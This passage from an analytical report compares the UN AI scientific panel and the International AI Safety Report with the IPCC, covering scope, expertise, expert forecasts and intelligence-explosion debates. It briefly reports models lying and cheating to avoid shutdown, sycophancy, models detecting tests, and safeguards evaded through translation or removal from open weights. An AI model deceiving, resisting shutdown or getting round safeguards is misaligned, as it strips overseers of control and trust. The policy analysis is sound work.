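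Expertise is a harder problem, because dividing the UN panel's 40 members evenly among its seven domains would leave about six for each. The IPCC has more than 200 authors and review editors for each of its three working groups. When the UN panel reports a broad consensus about wages, most of the members who agree are unlikely to be labour economists, so their agreement adds little to what the few specialists already thought.

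People who know AI well can still miss important harms. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined nearly 460,000 model cards, the descriptions developers publish with their models on Hugging Face. It extracted about 3,000 distinct mentions of risk and compared them with the risks researchers discuss and with real incidents. Developers wrote mostly about technical problems such as bias, while researchers paid more attention to effects on society. Both groups said little about fraud and manipulation, which are common in the incident records. A panel made up only of these two groups might overlook the same harms.

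The list of AI risks also has no obvious limit. *The AI Risk Repository* began with 777 risks, and by September 2025 the database had grown to 1,600, according to The Global Observatory. That count overstates the variety, because the compilers drew on many overlapping lists, so the same danger can appear several times under different names. Even so, a 40-member panel could not assess every risk each year.

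The UN panel therefore has to choose which risks and opportunities to cover. It says its report covers only some of the most pressing ones, but does not explain how it picked them. It suggests topics for later briefs as varied as child safety, courts, financial markets and space. In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) argues that deciding what counts as a risk or an opportunity is always partly political. Tucker and colleagues also asked why the panel chose the attack on Hugging Face as the first incident to study.

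The IPCC's choice of topics is also political, since governments agree on the outlines of its reports, but the link to greenhouse gases limits what governments can add. An AI panel has no such limit, so it has a greater need to publish why it includes some topics and leaves out others.

### Where the two AI reports draw the line

The Safety Report covers only general-purpose AI and only its risks, which kept the task manageable. Pouget and colleagues describe three main parts in the interim edition of May 2024: what the models could do, how well people could test them and make them safer, and specific dangers such as malicious use.

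They also point out that this left out most of AI. General-purpose models are a small part of the field, and recommendation algorithms and facial recognition were already having large effects on societies. The interim edition did not cover errors like the one in January 2020, when police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed because facial recognition software had wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to a shop's security video.

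The boundary has also become harder to defend. Employers can now ask a general-purpose model to rank job applicants. The Safety Report's scope includes any bias in that ranking but excludes the same bias in older hiring software, even though the effect on applicants is the same.

Ireland's dissent in 2024 was about the other restriction, the focus on risks. Its representative called the general tone "excessively negative", but the British government had commissioned a report on risks, so the objection makes more sense as a complaint about the commission. Ireland has an interest in the industry's success, since Google and Meta run their European businesses from Dublin. But Pouget and colleagues thought many other countries cared at least as much about the benefits as about the risks.

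The IPCC has dealt with a similar problem. Working Group III estimates what it would cost to stop using fossil fuels, which accounts for much of their benefit without a separate volume on the subject. The Safety Report could similarly estimate what useful work each safeguard it discusses would prevent or delay. This would answer part of Ireland's complaint without doubling the report's length.

The UN panel set out to cover benefits and harms together. Its seven domains include science, health, education, farming, the economy, security and human rights. Its report also discusses some systems that the Safety Report leaves out. For example, it discusses the Romanian presidential election that the country's constitutional court annulled. Test accounts on one platform reportedly saw several times more content supporting one candidate than supporting his rival, though the platform disputed this.

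But the UN panel names general-purpose AI as its main topic, which makes its balance of benefits and harms misleading in places. Salvaggio noticed that the panel tends to illustrate harms with large language models and benefits with other kinds of AI, and the text mostly supports him. The panel credits AI with predicting the structures of 200 million proteins and with screening over 600,000 people in India for a diabetic eye disease, but specialised systems did both. Many of its gravest warnings concern chatbots and agents. There are exceptions to this pattern, including a trial in Türkiye in which a carefully designed AI tutor helped school students practise mathematics.

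This could lead a minister to think that restricting chatbots would mean giving up eye screening, although a government could restrict chatbots and still pay for eye screening. The panel does say that task-specific systems are easier to govern in high-stakes settings, but it would help if it also listed the benefits and harms of each kind of system side by side.

The UN panel's mandate also covers only part of some risks. It excludes military topics, including chemical and biological misuse that concerns the military, so the panel can assess the risk of a terrorist making a virus with AI's help but not the risk of an army doing so.

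### Whether AI harms have authors

Salvaggio thinks the panel has overlooked a cause that many AI harms share, the decisions of the people who build and sell the technology. He calls the panel's account of AI the "system from nowhere", because it often describes what a model does without mentioning who made it do so. He cites the panel's statement that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them. He points out that companies strengthened this habit by training the chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and that executives released them anyway. He makes the same complaint about a passage on models "lying and cheating to avoid being shut down".

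Both quotations are accurate, but Salvaggio leaves out some context. The sentence on sycophancy begins by explaining that people prefer responses that agree with them, and the same paragraph mentions systems "rewarded for validation", which implies that someone does the rewarding. Elsewhere in the United Nations report, the panel says outright that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable" and notes that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release.

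Some of his other criticisms are weaker. He writes that the panel relies on benchmark scores without acknowledging their limits, but the panel warns that models may memorise answers, recognise when someone is testing them, or score so well that a test stops being useful. His criticism about labour is more accurate. The panel mentions data annotation as part of the supply chain and says the chain needs more study, but it does not discuss annotators' pay or working conditions.

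He also quotes a letter from the co-chairs, Bengio and Ressa. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* confirms that they wrote of consequential decisions by "a handful of companies and a handful of governments". But the United Nations lists the letter separately from the report, as a personal message, so the panel's other 38 members need not agree with it.

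What remains of his argument is that the panel is inconsistent. It blames developers' choices when it discusses persuasion, but writes mostly about what models do when it discusses deception and loss of control. There may be a good reason for this. Companies choose to make a product engaging, but nobody chooses to make a model resist shutdown, and researchers do not fully understand why models sometimes do. Still, developers decide whether to release such a model, and the panel could say so each time. The panel does not seem to have changed its approach by September, since Tucker and colleagues made a similar complaint about its brief on the Hugging Face attack.

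Salvaggio holds up the IPCC as a better example because it reminds readers year after year that people are causing global warming. The IPCC had to establish this. Scientists ran climate models with and without human influences and compared the results with the observed record. *How the global community can come together to understand AI’s risks* recalls that the IPCC called the human influence "discernible" in 1995. By 2021 the IPCC called it unequivocal. Its best estimate was that people had caused 1.07 degrees of warming by the 2010s, almost exactly the amount observed.

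However, the climate also changes naturally, so scientists needed this work to show that people were responsible this time. AI needs no equivalent, because everyone knows that people make it. Salvaggio wants the panel to say which people are responsible, and the IPCC is a poor model for that. In April 2014, governments removed charts of emissions by country income group from a Working Group III summary, partly because they feared how the charts might be used in treaty negotiations.

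Researchers outside the IPCC have been more specific about who produces emissions. In 2014 Richard Heede traced 63 per cent of industrial carbon dioxide and methane emissions since 1751 to 90 producers of fossil fuels and cement. The UN panel could similarly name AI developers, since governments do not approve its text. But naming developers would not give AI risks a common unit, because two decisions by the same company, one about how a chatbot flatters users and one about what an agent may do online, can lead to harms that nobody knows how to compare.

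### Many disciplines on one scale

Defenders of an AI panel can point out that climate change also spans many subjects. The IPCC's working groups bring together physicists, doctors, farming specialists and economists who would otherwise seldom read each other's journals.

The IPCC also compares harms that have no common unit. Since 2001 it has published a chart with bars for five kinds of concern, including damage to vulnerable ecosystems such as coral reefs, extreme weather, and abrupt changes such as the collapse of an ice sheet. Each bar changes colour as the temperature rises to show where experts judge that the added risk becomes moderate, high or very high, so they don't have to convert damage to reefs and damage from heatwaves into the same unit.

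An AI panel could draw a similar chart with bars for cyberattack, persuasion and job loss. It would need a replacement for temperature, possibly the computing power used in training. The European Union's AI Act already presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, about 17 times what DeepMind used for Chinchilla.

Computing power is a better scale for some of the chart's bars than for others. The UN panel reports that developers can tune even small open models to be as persuasive as frontier models, so the persuasion bar might turn red well below the EU's threshold. Most hiring software and facial recognition would never reach that threshold. A panel could use a separate capability scale for each risk, as OpenAI does with its thresholds for biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The chart would then give governments a common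 vocabulary for severity, but it would not show the effect of a given increase in computing power across all the risks.

### General-purpose models as a shared source

Another reply is that many of the risks now come from the same few models. Someone can ask a single chatbot for help with a virus, a computer attack or a fraudulent email, and its developer can reduce several risks at once by limiting access or blocking dangerous requests. Many emerging safety practices already focus on the models, through better testing, safeguards on inputs and outputs, and limits on access. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* attributes this focus to concern about the models' increasing capabilities.

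The risks' shared source is a good defence of the Safety Report's narrow scope, because the report's writers can study one kind of technology and its dangers. It is a weaker argument for a panel on AI as a whole. Brookings' *The myth of the monolith* describes AI as many different technologies that need different kinds of testing, and warns that treating them as one can mean trying to "boil the ocean".

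The effect of even a single AI model depends on who uses it and what for, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whatever its source. In medicine, for example, the United Nations report notes that general-purpose AI saves doctors time on paperwork, but patients also consult the same systems about symptoms, where an error could be serious. The panel concludes that evaluators should test the whole deployed system, including its tools, surroundings and users. If that is right, no panel can assess a model once and apply the result to every risk.

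### Separate panels for separate risks

If AI risks have little in common, governments could assign each one to a separate panel of specialists. Labour economists could assess jobs, and virologists could assess biological misuse. Each panel would be smaller, and its members could judge one another's findings. Pouget and colleagues suggested a milder version, in which the UN would split its report among working groups and each group would partner with the outside organisations best suited to its subject.

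With separate panels, one panel's solution may create a problem for another. After governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, manufacturers replaced many of them with hydrofluorocarbons. These do almost no damage to ozone, but some trap thousands of times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. The IPCC and the ozone treaty's technical panel published a joint report on the problem in 2005, but governments did not agree to cut the new chemicals until 2016.

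Open-weight AI models already raise a conflict of this kind. A panel on development might favour them because a country can adapt them to its own languages, keep sensitive data at home and continue using them if the developer withdraws support. A panel on security might oppose the most capable ones because users can remove safeguards and nobody can recall a model after release. The UN panel discusses both sides in the same passage, which neither specialised panel would have much reason to do.

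Other connections are easier to miss. The UN panel notes that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little digital text. Experts on language might treat those languages mainly as a fairness issue, and experts on misuse might test only in English, so both groups might fail to notice that a criminal could get around a safeguard by translating the request.

Seven separate panels would have 21 pairs of subjects to check for connections. A single panel with specialist subgroups would have the same 21 pairs, but its members would at least read one another's drafts. The UN panel could also use some of its planned briefs for problems that cross its domains. In a brief on open-weight models, for instance, its specialists in security, language and economic development would have to agree on a text or publish their reasons for disagreeing.

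## Whether experts agree, and whether a panel needs them to

Specialists who publish their reasons for disagreeing first have to work out what they disagree about. They may dispute what has happened, what caused it, how likely a future event is, or what to do about it. Evidence can settle disputes about what happened and why, and can narrow disputes about what is likely, but deciding what to do also depends on values.

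Genetically modified crops show how these questions can separate over time. Velasco and colleagues recall that the crops' safety was fiercely disputed in the 1990s and 2000s. Decades of studies then converged on the finding that approved crops were no riskier to health than conventional ones. The remaining arguments are mostly about ethics, economics and governance.

The IPCC reports on observations, causes and probabilities, such as the warming so far, the share that people caused, and the likely range of future warming. It leaves value judgments to governments, and in 2001 it said that deciding what counts as dangerous climate change is a value judgment. An AI panel therefore would not need experts to agree on how much risk is acceptable.

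AI experts disagree about causes and probabilities even when they accept the same observations. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes two interpretations of AI researchers' current use of AI in their work. Some observers see the start of the "intelligence explosion" that the computer scientist I. J. Good described in 1964, in which machines design ever better machines. Others compare the change to programmers' move from machine code to modern programming languages.

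### What surveys of experts measure

AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Some estimated when machines would outperform people at every task, and their combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047. Others estimated when every occupation could be fully automated, and their combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance by 2116. These should be nearly the same event, since a machine that is better at every task could do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the gap of about 69 years as evidence that a question's wording strongly affects the answer.

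The first date was also 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, and the second was 48 years earlier. The release of ChatGPT between the two surveys may explain some of the change. A panel that quoted either date without the question's wording and the survey's year would give governments a false impression of precision.

The survey also asked about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 researchers answered one version, with a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures. At a public event on the subject at Harvard University, the median answer to a similar question was between 40 and 60 per cent. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most, so these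 estimates depend heavily on who gives them.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. For Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), they answered questions between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

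- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Multiplying these chances by the 80 per cent gives a rough overall chance of 20 per cent by 2039 and 40 per cent by 2050.

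This question is partly about other people's opinions, because it asks what most of the panel will agree on. Such questions are easy to misinterpret. In an earlier survey of the panel, the institute asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI most closely matched a scenario of rapid progress. The average answer was 23 per cent, which the institute first reported as the probability of the scenario. It corrected the wording after readers objected.

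Experts are also unsure of their own answers. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. It may matter more to a government that a typical expert finds a wide range of dates plausible than that experts disagree with each other.

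The panel's short-term forecasts are easier to check. When the 2026 survey opened, the longest time horizon at 80 per cent success was about 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. The experts may therefore have been too cautious, at least about tests of software skills.

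### Forecasts that moved and moved back

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expects faster change than most of the panel. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and quickly surpasses people. By December, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. The group explained that it now expected AI to speed up research less before full automation. The new model's central dates were May 2031 for an automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, according to 一色 (2026), in the Japanese article *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*.

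The group then shortened its forecasts again, slightly at first. In November 2026 it published the update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites. The group had pushed its dates back by several years and then brought them forward again within about a year, which suggests that any one version deserves limited trust, even though forecasters should change their minds when they get new evidence.

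Many of these forecasts are about different things:

| Forecaster | Milestone | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| **AI Impacts, 2023** | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| **AI Impacts, 2023** | Every occupation can be fully automated | 2116 |
| **Forecasting Research Institute, 2026** | AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success | 2030 |
| **Forecasting Research Institute, 2026** | Most of the panel agree that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
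| **AI Futures Project, December 2025** | A leading company would rather dismiss its programmers than stop using AI to code | 2031 |
| **AI Futures Project, December 2025** | AI is much better than the best people at almost all mental tasks | 2034 |

One person could, without contradiction, expect AI to automate coding in 2031 and to outperform most professionals in every office job in 2050. But different definitions cannot explain the whole gap. A system much better than the best people at almost all mental tasks would probably meet the panel's definition of AGI if it was on sale and cheap enough, yet the two central dates are 16 years apart.

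### Normal technology or automated research

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal" technology, by which they mean a tool that people can and should keep control of and whose effects will take decades to spread through the economy. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not mean unimportant.

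Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people to adopt them. The first can happen quickly while the other two stay slow. When factories first replaced steam engines with electric motors, they gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, courts and banks to change at a similar pace, partly because mistakes there have serious consequences and regulators demand evidence.

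They also doubt that superintelligence would be impossible to control, because people can limit the power they give a system, however capable it is. They think drastic measures to prevent a loss of control, such as restricting advanced AI to a few companies, could do harm by concentrating power. They would rather make society resilient, for example by improving defences against cyberattacks.

Those who expect AI to automate AI research think the AI industry could change much faster than others. An AI company can use a new model on the day it finishes training, without waiting for customers such as hospitals to buy it. If the model helps build a better successor, the company can repeat the process. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, his survey of recent forecasts, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He reports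 that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and wants developers to pause.

The best argument in *AI as Normal Technology* is about how slowly other organisations adopt AI, so it is weaker against this forecast. Naam objects more directly in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from OpenAI and Google on the research tasks that AI completes inside those companies. He finds that the tasks are much shorter than would be expected from METR's tests, and that from June to October the length of task OpenAI's systems could complete with 80 per cent success grew much more slowly than forecasters had projected. He suggests this is partly because test designers choose tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real research is messier.

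Four months of data from one company cannot establish a trend, and Naam notes that Anthropic has not published comparable figures. But he and the AI Futures Project at least disagree about something measurable. Naam's objection fails if systems inside the companies begin to complete week-long research projects reliably, and the fast forecasts for 2027 will have been wrong if those systems still need frequent help in 2028.

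### Where opponents agree

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The interviewees agreed that AI could in principle improve itself repeatedly, and that coding assistants would gradually become autonomous developers. They disagreed about what would follow and when, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers were.

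A year later, researchers from both groups jointly warned that automated research could compress years of AI progress into months or less (Chan, Winter and colleagues, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, 28 September 2026). The paper's co-authors include Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

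Their case depends on the returns to research effort, which they call *r*. Roughly, *r* is the number of times AI capability doubles when research effort doubles:

**Growth in capability = 2 ^ *r* for each doubling of research effort**

If *r* is 1.2, doubling the effort makes AI about 2.3 times as capable. Once AI does all the research, that gain becomes extra effort for the next round, so each round brings a larger gain than the last. If *r* is 0.8, doubling the effort makes AI only about 1.7 times as capable, and each round's gain is smaller than the last. 董 says in *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a Chinese account of the paper, that the paper cites central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for *r*, based on the history of three areas of AI research. If research were fully automated and similar returns continued, progress could become ten times faster within about 18 months.

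Both conditions are uncertain. InfoCom notes that a shortage of hardware, tasks that resist automation, or falling returns could slow or prevent an explosion. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and attribute the forecast of full automation within a few years to "some experts". They agree that an explosion is possible and that governments should prepare for it, but they give no probability of their own in their summary.

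The joint paper also recommends policies, including auditors inside companies and a speed limit on the growth of capabilities. The UN panel could not recommend policies under its mandate, but its co-chair signed the paper less than three months after presenting the panel's report. Because people chose whether to sign, the paper cannot show how common their view is. HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* notes that Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not take part.

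Narayanan and Kapoor were not among the named lead authors either, but they had already published a joint essay with opponents from the AI Futures Project, in the magazine *Asterisk* in November 2025. They agreed that researchers had not solved alignment, that transparency and auditing would help, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. They still disagreed about how likely one was.

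A larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found apparent agreement on probabilities. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks and judged that 18 of them had more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changed.

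The study's examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Hurricane Katrina exceeded the financial figure in 2005, causing about $125 billion in damage. An expert who expected one very expensive computer attack could therefore give the same answer as one who expected a pandemic. Seeing the group's answers can also encourage people to conform. The study is better evidence about which risks worry experts most, such as dangerous capabilities and competition between developers, than about the probability of mass deaths.

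In *Governments Can't Agree on What AI Actually Is* (Foreign Policy, 2026), Nagar argues that international action on AI has been weak partly because governments, too, have different ideas of what the technology is. Some people use "AI" to mean chatbots, others superintelligent machines, and others ordinary software that learns from data. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to using the word "vehicle" for every form of transport. A panel could largely fix this by saying which kind of system each finding covers.

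Nagar thinks a second disagreement, over how fast and how deeply AI will change society, matters more. He contrasts the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects a "nontrivial but modest" economic effect over decades, with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who expects rapid change in nearly every sector. A government that agrees with Acemoglu has little reason to accept costly limits on AI. But agreement on the science would not guarantee that governments act, as the history of climate policy shows.

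Governments may be able to agree on part of the subject without settling this dispute. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), from GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, argues that the major powers are starting to agree about the most catastrophic risks, though it describes the evidence as scattered. If so, governments might accept an assessment of those risks sooner than one on jobs or economic growth.

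### How uncertain climate science was in 1990

Supporters of an AI panel point out that the IPCC also began before scientists agreed. Its first report, in 1990, found that the world had warmed by 0.3 to 0.6 degrees over the previous century. That was broadly what climate models predicted, but natural variation could also have produced it. The authors wrote that unequivocal detection of the enhanced greenhouse effect was "not likely for a decade or more". Later reports became steadily firmer:

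| Report | Finding about human influence |
|---|---|
| **1990** | Observed warming could be largely natural |
| **1995** | The balance of evidence suggests a discernible influence |
| **2001** | Greenhouse gases likely caused most of the warming of the past 50 years (66–90%) |
| **2007** | They very likely caused most of the warming since the mid-twentieth century (over 90%) |
| **2013** | Human influence was extremely likely to be the main cause (at least 95%) |
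| **2021** | It is unequivocal that people have warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land |

A panel does not need to wait for experts to agree. When the IPCC published its 1990 report, scientists could not yet show that people had caused the observed warming, but governments found the report useful enough to negotiate a climate convention within two years.

Critics can answer that climate scientists in 1990 disagreed about much less. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius had calculated in 1896 that more carbon dioxide would warm the planet. In 1990 the IPCC said it was certain that a natural greenhouse effect existed and that human emissions were increasing the gases responsible. Scientists still lacked a clear enough signal in the temperature record. AI researchers have plenty of observations, but no comparable theory for predicting what will happen next.

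The critics are right about this difference, and it limits what supporters can promise. Climate scientists grew more certain partly because the world kept warming, by more than half a degree between 1990 and 2021, and partly because they found patterns that only greenhouse gases could explain. For example, the upper atmosphere cooled while the lower atmosphere warmed, whereas a brighter sun would have warmed both. The IPCC helped scientists compare this evidence, but meetings alone would not have produced agreement.

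Some disputes about AI may end the same way, and sooner. By the early 2030s, everyone will know whether AI automated coding by 2031. But years without a catastrophe wouldn't settle a dispute about the probability of extinction, because they would be compatible with both a low risk and a serious one.

### Building consensus or mapping disagreement

Rishi Bommasani, a computer scientist at Stanford University, thinks the AI community should work towards consensus instead of waiting for it. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, he distinguishes between producing evidence, bringing it together, and forming a consensus. He considers the Safety Report the best example of bringing evidence together, and says no established body forms a consensus.

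He prefers NeurIPS because more than 16,000 people attended in 2024, from many countries and disciplines, and because scientists already respect its judgments. He suggests starting with inexpensive trials. A permanent working group could lead discussions year-round, and the conference could invite papers that try to reconcile conflicting evidence. It could also hold debates on disputed questions and survey researchers before and after each one.

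Bommasani gives three answers to the charge that AI researchers disagree too much. Climate scientists also disagreed strongly and reached consensus only through sustained effort. People who disagree about the largest questions can still agree on smaller ones, such as the need for better measurements. They can also agree on how to reduce their uncertainty. The Safety Report, for instance, found broad agreement that experts should judge openly released models by how much risk the models add to what already exists, but disagreement about how much they add.

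Bommasani's two examples of questions for the conference are which tests of AI models deserve trust and how laws should decide which models to cover. He does not propose asking it whether AI will cause a catastrophe. On the second question, some researchers favour thresholds based on computing power, some think computing power is a poor guide to risk, and others would combine it with additional measures. These are good subjects for a machine learning conference, but NeurIPS would be less suited to reaching a consensus about jobs or elections, on which most of its members have no special expertise. Bommasani also acknowledges that AI companies provide much of the conference's funding and employ many of its leaders and attendees, but he thinks rules on conflicts of interest could manage this.

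Andy Stirling, a science policy researcher at the University of Sussex, made the opposing case about scientific advice in general. In *Keep It Complex*, a 2010 article in *Nature*, he argued that experts should resist pressure to give a single answer when knowledge is uncertain. Their advice should be "plural and conditional", showing how the conclusions change with the assumptions. Politicians then have to take responsibility for their decisions and cannot claim that the science left them no choice.

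An AI panel that followed this approach would report the views of both Naam and the AI Futures Project, and explain what each expects to see over the next two years. Its report would keep the extreme possibilities that, as Bommasani concedes, a search for consensus tends to leave out. These are also the risks AI experts disagree about most.

Mapping expert disagreement carries a risk, because AI companies could fund researchers to sustain doubts that suit them, much as Exxon publicly emphasised doubts about climate science. A panel therefore has to weigh the evidence for each position as well as list who holds it, and calibrated language gives it a way to do both.

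### Three AI claims on the confidence grid

On the IPCC's grid, "agreement" refers to how consistent the findings are in the literature, so authors cannot fill it in by taking a poll. Here is how a panel might place three claims about AI:

| Claim | Evidence | Agreement | What authors could write |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI models can complete much longer software tasks than in 2024** | Robust | High | Very high confidence |
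| **AI has reduced young people's employment in exposed occupations in rich countries** | Medium | Low | Low confidence, with reasons |
| **Automated research will compress years of AI progress into months before 2030** | Limited | Low | The two ratings only |

The first claim deserves to be included because several organisations have found large gains using different tests. Naam also accepts that the task lengths have grown, though he thinks the tests exaggerate what AI can do in real work. The claim doesn't cover real work, and a broader version that did would need a lower rating.

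The UN panel cites American and Danish data that support different conclusions about employment. A labour minister would learn that the question is still open and that comparable data from more countries would be worth paying for.

The evidence for the third claim comes mainly from companies' own figures and from estimates of *r* in a few areas of research. Experts' forecasts cannot raise the rating much, because many rely on the same material. Readers might take the lack of a probability to mean the event is improbable, so the panel would need to say plainly that nobody can yet give a well-founded probability. It should still describe the possibility, because the consequences could be severe.

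The panel could make the third claim more useful by dividing it into steps: how much AI research AI already does, whether that speeds up progress, and whether returns would stay high after full automation. If evaluators inside several companies confirmed the first step with a common method, the next edition could raise its evidence rating from limited to medium. Governments would then know that part of the case was stronger, even if Naam and the AI Futures Project still disagreed about 2027.
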